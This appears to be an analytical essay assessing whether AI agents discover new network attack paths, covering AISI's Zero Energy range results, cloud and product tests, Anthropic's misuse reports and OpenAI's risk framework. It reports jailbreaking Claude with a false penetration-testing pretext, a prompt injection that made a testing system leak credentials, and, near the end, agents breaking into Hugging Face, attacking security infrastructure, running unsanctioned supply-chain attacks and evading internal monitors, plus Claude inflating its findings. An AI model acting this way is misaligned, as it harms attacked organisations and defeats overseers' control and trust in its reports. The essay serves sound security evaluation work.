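AISI says the range had "no known attack path". How much this means depends on how hard people had looked for one.

The claim that the NCSC's reviewers found no complete route comes from Diario TI, which takes it from a summary by another outlet, Madrobot. Other press accounts mention the review but don't give its outcome. The claim is second-hand but plausible, since AISI would presumably have closed any complete route that the reviewers reported.

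SpecterOps, which develops BloodHound, helped to build the network, so somebody very likely ran BloodHound on it, although no press account mentions this. If so, the builders probably removed most of the routes created by careless permissions, including the certificate errors that SpecterOps has written about extensively.

Architecture reviewers can check whether a design makes sense, but they may miss a mistake someone makes later while setting up a machine. Diario TI reports that AISI's own review missed a misconfigured router, which turned out to be very important.

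AISI wrongly predicted that the range would outlast every model released in 2026. This is indirect evidence that the builders knew of no practical route through it, since they would hardly have been so confident if they had. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to hold for at least several months. He wrote that the models "blew through" the defences in the first test, according to News' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

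But AISI may have underestimated the models. CursDeGuvernare reports that cyber capabilities advanced faster than the institute forecast in 2026, even though it kept raising its forecasts. Neither a prediction nor a review can replace a dated list of anticipated attack paths, and no press account mentions such a list.

### The results

| Model | Successful runs | 95% lower bound on success rate | Median time | Median cost |
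|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |

The lower bounds in the table follow from the number of runs and do not come from AISI. A model with success rate p succeeds twelve times in a row with probability p¹². A 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so the lower bound is the value of p for which p¹² = 0.025, or about 74%. Eleven successes in eleven runs give about 72%. An infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. If that run counts as a failure, the model's lower bound falls to about 62%.

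These bounds apply to further attempts on the same range. AISI ran the agents many times, but on only one network, so we can't infer how many other hardened networks they could take over.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget. Both models cost a median of roughly $10 to $11 per hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

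AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. At least six of the twelve runs took the median time of 15.4 hours or longer, and the rest took at least 5.3 hours each, for a total of at least 124 hours. The test period was at most 96 hours, so AISI must have done some of the runs at the same time. This makes it less likely that the agents succeeded because of something left over from an earlier run.

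GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but press accounts don't give its number of attempts. Even two failures would be good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is better. If the two models were equally good and 12 of their 14 combined runs succeeded, both failures would fall to GPT-5.6 Sol by chance only once in 91 cases. The number of attempts matters much more for estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's true success rate, which could be as high as 84% after two failures but only about 26% after twelve.

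GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, failed on Zero Energy despite having most of the individual skills that the security company Irregular tested in a separate evaluation. In short challenges that each tested one skill, it averaged 94% on network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both. GPT-5.6 Sol may have failed on Zero Energy because it couldn't combine these skills in an unfamiliar environment, or because it couldn't keep going for long enough. Its weaker ability to find flaws could also have been decisive if the only open routes required finding one.

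### How new behaviour became new techniques

According to Help Net Security, the agents' experiments and tool-building drew on cryptography, the inner workings of operating systems, and the analysis of protocols (the rules by which programs exchange messages). It sounds like the agents were studying how the services behave rather than searching the directory for carelessly granted permissions. We would expect this if the builders had already removed most such permissions.

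Several press accounts go further than the statements quoted from AISI. Help Net Security writes that the models devised new techniques. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* says they did not rely solely on known ones, and UNIAN refers to experimental attack methods that no AI had used before. AISI says it had not observed this behaviour on its earlier ranges, and Engadget quotes it as referring to "novel behavior". An agent can behave in a way that is new to AISI's tests by rediscovering something a human researcher published years ago.

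The earlier ranges also gave agents less reason to do research. AISI built them as chains of weaknesses without defensive tools, so an agent could succeed by recognising each weakness and exploiting it. An older model might have formed and tested hypotheses if the task had required it. Evaluators could look for this behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs on Zero Energy, which would show whether the newer models experiment better than it did or whether it did not experiment at all.

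An agent may also have to write its own tools because endpoint protection often recognises and blocks popular attack programs. The new tool might do exactly what the blocked program did.

Novelty also affects how to classify the models under OpenAI's safety framework. One of the framework's two criteria for the Critical level concerns "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September, relied on the other criterion, about unknown software flaws. A News reports that AISI's researchers thought the Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating for both models.

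The results fit the criterion about strategies fairly well if "novel" means that the network's owners had not foreseen the route. OpenAI's definition doesn't require every step to be new to the field. The results fit "end-to-end" less well, because the router error let the agents skip the beginning of the attack.

### The router error

AISI intended the agents to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and then work inwards. But a misconfigured router trusted connections falsely marked as internal, so the agents could reach protected services and domain controllers directly from their starting machine. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the agents began from "a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no login credentials.

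This affects the claim of novelty in two ways. First, the agents' routes were shorter than any route through the network AISI meant to build. The agents skipped the outward-facing machines, and they may have skipped much of the corporate and management forests if they could contact the research domain's controllers from the start. Second, if the reviewers did look for a complete route and found none, they were considering a network in which an outsider could not contact those controllers. They might have found a route themselves if they had known about the router.

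There is a good reply to the second point. Signed traffic and a separate administrator's workstation mainly protect against an intruder who is already inside. Reviewers who assessed those controls must have thought about such an intruder, and had probably considered at least some of the routes an attack could take from there. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed, presumably with the same router in place, so access to internal services did not make the rest easy.

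Exploiting the router did not take a new technique either. Forging the origin of a connection is an old trick, and network engineers routinely set up routers to reject such traffic. It is debatable whether this step should count as part of the agents' path. AISI regards the router's setting as an error in the range, but real companies also misconfigure their routers, and an attacker who noticed would take advantage.

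The next version of Zero Energy should help because it will have separate outside and inside starting positions. Fakti.bg reports that AISI will also strengthen the network's isolation. If the models succeed again from inside, that will confirm that they can do the internal part without relying on a faulty router. Runs from outside will test the part they skipped.

### Credential Guard and missing updates

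Two other weaknesses in the range might have let the agents use familiar techniques.

Windows has a feature called Credential Guard that uses virtualization to keep login secrets in a separate part of memory, which even an intruder with full control of the machine can't normally read. AISI turned it off because the range's computers were virtual machines, and Credential Guard did not work well inside them.

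Stealing credentials from memory is among the best-documented attack techniques. With Credential Guard off, the agents may have used it where a well-run company would have blocked it. But the builders knew the feature was off, so they should have anticipated this. The last step probably didn't depend on Credential Guard being off, because domain controllers store the hashes of all the domain's accounts in the directory's database, which Credential Guard doesn't protect. The missing feature therefore matters mainly if the agents stole credentials from another machine on the way to the domain controller.

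The range's systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Microsoft publishes updates every month, so the Windows machines were at least two rounds behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An agent could have exploited a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed.

How new such a step would be depends on the model's training data. If the data covered the flaw, exploiting it would be an ordinary attack on an unpatched machine. If not, the agent, which had no internet access, would have had to rediscover by itself a flaw the field already knew about. In both cases, the owners could have closed that route by installing the updates.

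AISI can settle these questions from its transcripts. If no step needed remembered credentials or an already fixed flaw, neither weakness affects novelty.

### Limits that concern only realism

The remaining caveats affect how far the result applies to real attacks. They don't make the agents' routes any less new.

| Condition of the test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Nobody watched the network or responded to alerts | Whether a security team would have stopped the agents |
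| AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled | What users of the public versions can do |
| The network was small and had no cloud services | Whether the agents could handle the mixed networks that most companies run |
| There were no real users | How the agents would cope with people who change things or notice something odd |
| The only goal was to recover one hash | Whether the agents could go on to steal data or stay hidden |

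The lack of human defenders is the most important of these limits. GPT-6 Astra worked for a median of nearly two days, which would have given a security team time to notice its failed experiments. The model also seems relatively weak at stealth. In Irregular's challenges, it averaged 52% on avoiding detection, barely improving on GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the Zero Energy result as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

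If nobody interrupts an agent, it can make many noisy attempts and may find routes that a more cautious attacker would miss. Those routes are just as surprising to the owners, even if an alert team would have stopped the agent halfway through.

The disabled safeguards normally determine who can use the models' abilities. According to UNIAN, OpenAI says that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and requires separate verification for its cybersecurity functions.

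The network's small size makes the result less realistic but arguably makes it stronger evidence of novelty. In a company with thousands of computers, nobody can list every route, so an agent that finds an unlisted one may only have looked where nobody else had time to. Experts can examine a small network much more thoroughly, so a route they overlooked there is more likely to be hard to see.

### A lower limit on what the models can do

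According to Diario TI, AISI regards its findings as a lower bound on the models' abilities because better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. In a statement reported by CursDeGuvernare, it said the results were evidence of substantial progress but needed a nuanced reading.

The argument is sound for the models' general ability. A model that succeeds in every run might also solve a harder network, but the Zero Energy test can't measure how much harder. Since the agents already had a 100% success rate, more support could only have made them faster or cheaper on this test.

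The 100% success rate can't be assumed for the network that AISI meant to build. With a correctly configured router, Credential Guard and current updates, the range would have been harder, and the success rate might have been lower.

Irregular's evaluation is another reason for caution. GPT-6 Astra solved one scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved, but its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This need not contradict AISI's result, because the two evaluators used different targets and may have set different standards for what counts as hardened.

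### Which grade of novelty does the evidence support?

The agents most likely found a new combination of known techniques, judging by AISI's announcement and press accounts of its technical report.

Replay is unlikely. AISI had planted no route, the network was private, and the agents had no internet access, so they could not have followed a walkthrough of Zero Energy. They might still have reused parts of attacks on other networks that they had read about. If the router error and the missing updates left a very short route, such as one published flaw in a newly reachable server, the attack would hardly count as a new combination. The long runs and the older model's failures make such an easy route less likely, although a run can also be long because an agent repeats a slow, familiar step many times.

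There is not enough evidence to say that the agents invented a new technique. They could have, since they used protocol analysis and cryptography, but the press accounts don't describe any step in enough detail to search the literature for it. AISI may have good reasons to withhold these details, especially if an agent found an unpublished flaw in a program that real companies use, so the lack of detail is not evidence that every step was already known.

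It is also unclear from the press accounts whether the runs took the same route. All of them may have started with the router, since it offered every agent the same shortcut. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took about a third of its median time, which is slight evidence that the agents were searching rather than repeating a memorised sequence, but one slow tool or a few unlucky mistakes could also explain the difference. The two Astra models come from the same developer and probably learned from much of the same data, so they may tend to use the same approach. AISI expects to test models from other companies, and it would be informative if those found different routes.

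## What have agents done on real systems?

AISI did not plant an attack route in Zero Energy, but it built the network for a test, and the faulty router was AISI's mistake. In a system people use for work, weaknesses come from ordinary decisions and oversights. The owners can also say whether they had foreseen the route an agent found, which helps distinguish a new combination of techniques from a familiar attack.

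What a system's owners say after an attack about which paths they had anticipated is weaker evidence than a dated list made beforehand. It is also hard to compare models on real systems. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* notes that the results of hunting for flaws in live products depend on the choice of system, the timing, the tools and luck, and that once a flaw is public, nobody can use it again to test whether a model can discover it.

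### A test on AISI's own cloud

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a two-week sprint in which its engineering, security and cyber teams used several leading models to look for errors in the setup of its research platform. The platform, where AISI's researchers work, runs on Amazon's cloud service. The teams attacked a separate staging copy, which held no real data but had the same defences and monitoring as the version in daily use. AISI says the findings applied equally to both.

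The imagined attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and could run commands on a developer's virtual machine. The attacker's goal was to gain more permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. This was an easier starting point than on Zero Energy, where the agents had no login.

The teams tried three methods.

| Method | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads the source code | Gave a coding agent the code and checked its reports | The most reports of serious problems, and the most false alarms |
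| An autonomous agent attacks the staging copy | Built the test, then let the agent work | Found a hidden misconfiguration |
| A security researcher directs a model | Approved each action and followed the best leads by hand | Found the same misconfiguration |

The misconfiguration was in the way the platform kept its users apart. An ordinary user could exploit it to reach other people's work and data without any action by the victims. The attack needed five independent steps. One model found it for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000 in tokens, not counting staff time. AISI has since fixed the misconfiguration.

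Many of the other findings were less useful. An experienced engineer checked the reports the model had produced from source code and found that many of the problems were less serious than it claimed, or impossible to exploit. Some were trade-offs AISI had made deliberately. Others were already dealt with elsewhere in the code, where the model had not checked. The teams sometimes had a second model filter the reports, but they still needed their most experienced engineers to assess the rest. Reading the code was the easiest method to start but took the most human time. Findings from an agent that attacks a running system are easier to judge, because reviewers can see whether it reached the data.

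British officials also had to check the findings when they ran models over public government code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings across nine organisations in a month, for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some were weaknesses the owners already knew about and had countered by other means. In one of the serious cases, an automated process treated text from a public comment as trusted input, so an outsider could have made it run commands and perhaps stolen its credentials. The total is a count of individual findings, so it doesn't show how many would combine into an attack path.

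All the models in AISI's cloud test found something worth fixing, though AISI says they had different strengths. It credits the £150 attack to one model with strong hacking skills. It doesn't name the model or say how many others failed to find the same route. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that many leading and near-leading models are about equally good at scanning code if the software around them is well designed. Perhaps most recent models can spot single errors and fewer can chain five steps together, but neither study tested this directly.

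A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, but a more advanced one detected repeated attempts to use other credentials and unexpected network traffic. Defenders may therefore catch an agent on an attack path they have never considered, if its search for that path produces enough suspicious activity.

### Grading the five-step path

The path was most likely a new combination of known techniques. It was new to the people responsible for the platform, and replay is unlikely because the path relied on an undiscovered error in a private system. AISI has published a general description of the platform, but it could hardly have included an error the platform's engineers didn't know about.

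AISI's claim of surprise is also fairly credible, since it had no reason to leave a known route to its researchers' data open and the admission is slightly embarrassing. Its engineers' belief that routine review would probably have missed the path is harder to check, because they formed it after seeing the path. Two of the three methods found the misconfiguration within two weeks, so it was perhaps not very hard to find with a capable model. But the second discovery is little evidence of that if the security researcher already knew what the autonomous agent had found.

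Nothing in AISI's account suggests a new technique. It mentions several independent techniques but doesn't describe them in enough detail for anyone to search the literature for them, which is sensible for the owner of the platform.

### Real products with no planted flaw

Irregular designed FrontierCyber to make tests on real systems repeatable. Each challenge specifies a system, a goal and a starting position, and the agent chooses how to reach the goal. For example, an agent that controls a phone app with no special permissions may have to get a file from the phone's download folder. The agent proves it succeeded by recovering a flag. Irregular resets the system after each run. It compares models only on the same snapshot of the benchmark and at the same time, because a flaw that is unknown during one test may be public by a later one.

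Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare two OpenAI models on 226 challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%).

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels don't match the results well. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on Easy challenges than on Medium or Hard ones. Nobody knows the solutions in advance, so Irregular estimates difficulty from clues such as how closely experts have already examined the code and how many steps an attack is likely to need. It warns that any single estimate may be wrong. The models can still be compared with each other because both faced the same challenges, but a claim such as "Astra can solve 39% of hard problems" is less certain because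 it depends on the labels.

The 86 solutions also aren't all discoveries, because some challenges use an old version of a program with a published flaw that the agent has to work out how to exploit. The published totals combine these with challenges that require finding an unknown flaw.

Astra found several previously unknown flaws. One, in a widely used database program, let anyone who could contact the server run commands with the program's rights. Another gave Astra control of a process in a common browser, but the testers had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which normally confines such an attack. Astra also found that an app on an up-to-date phone with permission to read text messages could change or delete them.

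The phone flaw resembles a permission error in Active Directory because the phone treated read access as write access. But all three examples are flaws in products, so they are only indirect evidence about attack paths through a company's network.

Some FrontierCyber challenges require a path through the parts of a single device. In one, a model combined several flaws in a phone into a new chain and gained access to private information. In another, where the only way in was a text message, a model tried to use the message to activate the phone's voice assistant. Some challenges also involve networks, but Irregular lists richer network settings, where an agent has to move between machines, services and credentials, as a future extension.

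Irregular tests longer operations in a separate suite called CyScenarioBench. Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. These results are better evidence of how well an agent can plan a whole attack, but the scenarios are constructed exercises, unlike the real products in FrontierCyber.

### OpenAI's own tests of Astra

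OpenAI also had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It says the model built an attack that, when the browser opened a file, broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several previously unknown flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

OpenAI rated the model Critical based on these tests and several benchmarks, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the browser attack first worked after 29 hours, against a version that lacked some of the public release's protections, and that Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the public version. These results also concern flaws in products, and for now they are the company's own claim because OpenAI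 is withholding the products' names while they may still be vulnerable.

The system card also reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which an agent receives the description of a published browser flaw, along with the fix, and has to exploit that flaw. In one task, however, Astra failed with the flaw it had been given and took control using a different published flaw that it recalled from memory. The score doesn't distinguish this from solving the original problem.

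OpenAI therefore assembled a second set of flaws, all disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. The same model can evidently replay a published attack in one run and find a new flaw in another.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Evidence of what agents have done on real systems comes from tests in which somebody asks an agent to look for a new attack path, and from intrusions in which attackers used agents. The best-documented early intrusion is a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers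 and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They got it to take part by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Groups of agents then mapped the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote programs to exploit them, collected credentials and tried them on other machines. They also sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

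People chose the targets and made the main decisions. They approved the move from looking for flaws to exploiting them, the use of stolen credentials, and the choice of data to take. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

The methods were mostly standard. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and its own software focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities". The flaw in the example, which let an attacker make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf, is of a long-documented type. Claude did more than run a ready-made attack, because it found this instance of the flaw and wrote its own code to exploit it, but the evidence is far from showing a new technique.

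It is harder to say whether the paths were new combinations, because Anthropic doesn't report which routes the victims had anticipated. A path made up of standard techniques could still have surprised them. The humans also supplied part of the plan through software that divided each attack into small tasks, tracked progress and moved the operation from one phase to the next. The agents worked out the details, including which stolen credentials opened which systems.

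Claude also made the kind of false claims that dos Santos later saw on GOAD. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

### Did later attackers go further?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further campaigns that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says that none of the cyber operations depended on an entirely novel technique. The attackers used stolen credentials, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, for example, went from one token stolen from a developer to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. AI made such attacks faster and let one person handle dozens of victims.

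Two cases come closer to new attack paths. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked political parties, media and think tanks in Europe. The activist usually got in through a previously undocumented timing flaw in how WordPress, a popular program for running websites, is reinstalled. On at least four sites, the flaw gave the activist an administrator account without valid credentials.

The case is consistent with Anthropic's general statement, because the WordPress flaw was new but exploiting a timing error is an old technique. Claude helped develop and debug the exploit. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether the model or the activist first noticed the flaw, so the case is weak evidence that an agent can discover a new flaw.

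The other case, GTG-10007, involved Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates. They had agents examine security products and network equipment around the clock. The agents hypothesized flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on laboratory copies. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in a month, and the operators confirmed several flaws in a major security product.

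Although this group had a stock of unpublished flaws, it often used simpler methods. Some of its hands-on intrusions began with weak or stolen credentials and exposed administration pages, and its agents then reused the passwords they found to reach other machines.

An attack path can also become routine for the attacker while it is still new to each victim. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 planted malicious instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system read. The system followed the instructions and disclosed its credentials. The criminal then repeated a successful attack path, with small changes, against about thirty AI companies in four days. The first use may have been a new combination of techniques, but the later attempts were closer to replay, even if none of the companies had foreseen the path.

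### Why reported attacks look familiar

Agents may be better at finding new attack paths than these campaigns suggest. An agent that can log in with a stolen password has no reason to look for an obscure chain of permissions. Reports also cover only detected intrusions, and defenders may be more likely to miss attacks they don't expect.

A hypothetical example shows how much these two effects could hide. Suppose an agent attacks 1,000 companies and gets into 950 of them through a familiar weakness. The other 50 are well hardened, and the agent gets into 20 of those (40%) through an unlisted path. If defenders notice half of the familiar attacks and a fifth of the unlisted ones, they will detect 475 familiar attacks and four unlisted ones. Unlisted paths would then make up less than 1% of detected attacks, even though the agent succeeds in 40% of the networks where it needs one.

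Anthropic's evidence has a somewhat different bias, because the company sees what attackers ask Claude to do as well as what victims report. It might be more likely to notice months of research into unknown flaws than a few questions about a stolen password. Anthropic also says it chose its 2026 cases because they were the most notable and novel it had found. New techniques should therefore be more common in the report than in misuse as a whole, so their absence is some evidence that they are rare. But the report can't include attackers who avoid detection or use another company's model.

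Many of the attackers Anthropic has studied did not use AI for work that would reveal new attack paths. Among the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed, 69% used the model to develop attack capabilities, mostly malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network. Attacks on Active Directory and its login tickets were also relatively rare. So few people asked an agent to look for a route to a domain administrator that the researchers were unlikely to see many new ones.

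The cyber campaigns in Anthropic's 2026 report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have additional safeguards, so the campaigns are not evidence of which routes attackers would take with those models.

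## Why does the difference matter for risk?

An agent that can only replay known attack paths threatens networks with common weaknesses, and their owners can stop it by fixing those weaknesses. An agent that finds new paths also threatens owners who have already closed every path they know about, and it isn't obvious what they should fix next.

### A thousand networks

Suppose an attacker uses an AI agent against 1,000 networks. Of these, 700 have a common route open, such as a reused administrator password. The owners of another 250 have closed the common routes but missed an unusual one, and nobody knows of a route into the last 50. These figures and the success rates that follow are invented.

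An agent that only replays known attacks gets into 80% of the first group, or 560 networks, and none of the rest. A second agent does equally well on the first group but can also discover new paths. It gets into 40% of the second group and 10% of the third, which adds 105 networks (100 + 5).

Discovery accounts for only 105 of the 665 break-ins, or 16%. But owners tend to harden the networks that hold something valuable. If a hardened network is worth ten times as much to an attacker as an ordinary one, those 105 are worth as much as 1,050 ordinary networks, nearly twice as much as the other 560.

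This conclusion depends heavily on counting a hardened network as worth ten ordinary ones. The two totals are equal at a factor of 560/105, or about 5.3. At a factor of three, the 105 hardened networks are worth only 315 ordinary ones, and replay does more damage. The right factor depends on the attacker. A criminal who will extort money from anyone has little reason to prefer a hardened victim, while a spy who wants one company's designs gains nothing by breaking into a different company.

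In the example, hardening also protects much less against the discovering agent than against the replaying one. Suppose half of the 700 owners close their common route, but each still has an unusual one. The replaying agent now gets into 280 networks instead of 560, a fall of 50%. The discovering agent gets into 280 + 240 + 5 = 525 instead of 665, a fall of 21%.

### Is speed or discovery the greater danger?

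Many security practitioners think that the main danger is faster and more frequent use of known methods. ReversingLabs collected several such reactions to the Cato experiment, in which an agent started outside a laboratory network and gained domain administrator access. Li Zhao of Black Duck Software advised defenders to assume that attackers can use AI to "scale and compress familiar attack paths". Damon Small, a board member of the security firm Xcape, expects future threats to come from agents that carry out known attack patterns at scale rather than from novel techniques.

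Their best evidence is the speed of the attack, which took 40 minutes in the fastest run. Randolph Barr, the head of security at Cequence Security, pointed out that response plans and on-call rotas are implicitly designed for an intruder who needs days to become a domain administrator. For comparison, a 2026 IBM report puts the average time to identify and contain a breach at 247 days.

Only two of Cato's ten attempts fully succeeded, so the true success rate could be from about 3% to 56%. Even a low rate can be enough for an attacker with many possible victims, since a 20% chance of success against each of 1,000 similar networks would yield about 200 break-ins. Attackers may not need entirely novel techniques either, since those Anthropic caught in 2026 did not depend on them, according to its misuse reports.

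OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, makes the case for taking discovery more seriously. It argues that novel cyber operations "generally pose the most serious threat, as they are unpredictable and scarce". OpenAI presumably means that scarcity leaves defenders with few examples to learn from. A cheap agent that can plan such operations would make them less scarce.

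The best evidence for this position is the two Astra models' success on Zero Energy. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying the models "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research".

People who worry more about scale can reply that attackers rarely need this ability. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real business networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If so, most attackers have an easier route to what they want. But this reply is reassuring only while the easier routes stay open, and it doesn't help an owner whose network a determined attacker has singled out. The Cato experiment used GPT-5.5, an older model than the one that failed on Zero Energy, so it can't show what the Astra models add.

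The two abilities are also less separate than the dispute suggests. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who runs attacks with language models, told ReversingLabs that the model "rarely fails on the individual steps" but often chooses the wrong next step. An agent that gets better at choosing will complete familiar paths more reliably and find more unlisted ones, so better models are likely to increase both dangers.

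Replay is still the more urgent problem for most owners, because they are probably in the group of 700. Discovery matters most to owners who have already done the ordinary work and have something an attacker can't get elsewhere.

### What counts as a "novel strategy"?

OpenAI uses a similar distinction in its framework to decide how carefully it must handle a model. The framework has two levels. OpenAI summarises High as capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical as capability that could introduce unprecedented new ones.

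In cybersecurity, a model can reach the High level by removing bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". One criterion for the Critical level also concerns hardened targets but requires "novel strategies", so much of the difference between the two levels depends on whether the model's strategies are novel.

A model at High needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it or uses it widely inside the company, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. The 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. In 2026 OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections, then released the model after concluding that they were sufficient.

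The wording suggests that a new combination of known techniques could count as a novel strategy, because a strategy is a plan and a plan can be new even if all its parts are old. OpenAI's argument about unpredictability also applies, since the network's owners did not foresee the path.

OpenAI's examples of Critical capabilities, however, suggest that a new combination of known techniques may not qualify. The examples are operations involving novel zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers) or novel methods of command and control (the means by which an intruder sends instructions to captured machines), which are new components rather than new arrangements of old ones. The framework also describes Critical capabilities in general as creating a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", whereas human penetration testers have been finding unlisted combinations for years.

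But cost also matters under the framework. When OpenAI decides which kinds of risk to track, it asks whether anyone could already achieve the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021. A team of experts could have found an unlisted path through a company's network in 2021, but hardly for $168, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy.

The framework covers severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One unlisted route into a small research company falls far short of that. A sensible reading would therefore count new combinations if a model can find them by itself, repeatedly, in networks whose compromise could cause harm on this scale. Zero Energy is some evidence that a model can find them by itself, but it was only one network.

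OpenAI did not have to settle the question for Astra, because it based the rating on the criterion about unknown software flaws. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, which fits its later failures on Zero Energy. A harder case would be a model that is poor at finding software flaws but very good at combining carelessly granted permissions. If only new components count as novel, that model would stay at High no matter how many hardened networks it could take over.

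### The developer's own network

OpenAI also worries that a model could attack the systems meant to contain it. Developers run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment whose builders, like those of a hardened network, have blocked every route they know. If they have done this well, an agent that can only replay known attacks will stay inside, but one that discovers new paths may get out.

Whether an agent would try an attack is a separate question, and the evidence on Astra is mixed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later tested whether models would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But AISI found in September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier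 OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people install.

Developers also rely on monitoring to catch an agent that breaks its restrictions. OpenAI reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Those tests were adversarial, and OpenAI's other evaluations suggest that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, a developer that might miss an escape attempt has more reason to care whether the agent can find a route nobody has closed.

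### Familiar alarms on an unfamiliar path

Owners can sometimes catch an intruder on a path they never considered, because most alarms respond to single actions. In the eight-step example, the owners did not know that the technician's account gave access to the room-booking server. Their monitoring software could still flag a change to the server's delegation list or a certificate request in a domain administrator's name. Since each step in a new combination is a documented technique, owners can in principle have an alarm for every step.

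A new technique is harder to catch because existing detection rules may not match it. But the intruder usually has to do something familiar afterwards, such as copying credentials or logging in to a machine the stolen account has never used. Owners can also set up a decoy account that has no legitimate use and treat any attempt to log in to it as an attack. The decoy works even if the owners don't know how the intruder got there.

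Longer paths give defenders more chances to stop an intruder. Suppose each step has a 20% chance of raising an alert that somebody acts on in time. An intruder would complete a three-step path 51% of the time (0.8³), but an eight-step path only 17% (0.8⁸). Hardening can therefore help even if it leaves a path open, because the intruder may have to take a longer one. The calculation assumes that the alerts are independent. If the security team ignores a whole class of alerts, extra steps that raise only those alerts add no protection.

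Searching for an unfamiliar path also takes time. A team that needs four hours to respond would be too late to stop Cato's 40-minute attack, but it would have a chance against even the fastest run on Zero Energy, which took over five hours, if the first alert came early. The networks and models were different, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the difficulty of discovery.

Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy can show whether an agent would evade a capable security team, because neither range had one. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI wanted future ranges to include real-time incident response, which Zero Energy still lacked.

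According to Mathur, AISI lists three barriers that a real attacker would still face: the safeguards and monitoring on leading models, the need to get into the network, and the need to avoid or outpace the defenders. Mathur doubts that these will stop a serious attack. The tests so far support neither his pessimism nor much confidence in the defenders, because none measured an agent trying to hide from people looking for it.

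### What the NCSC advises

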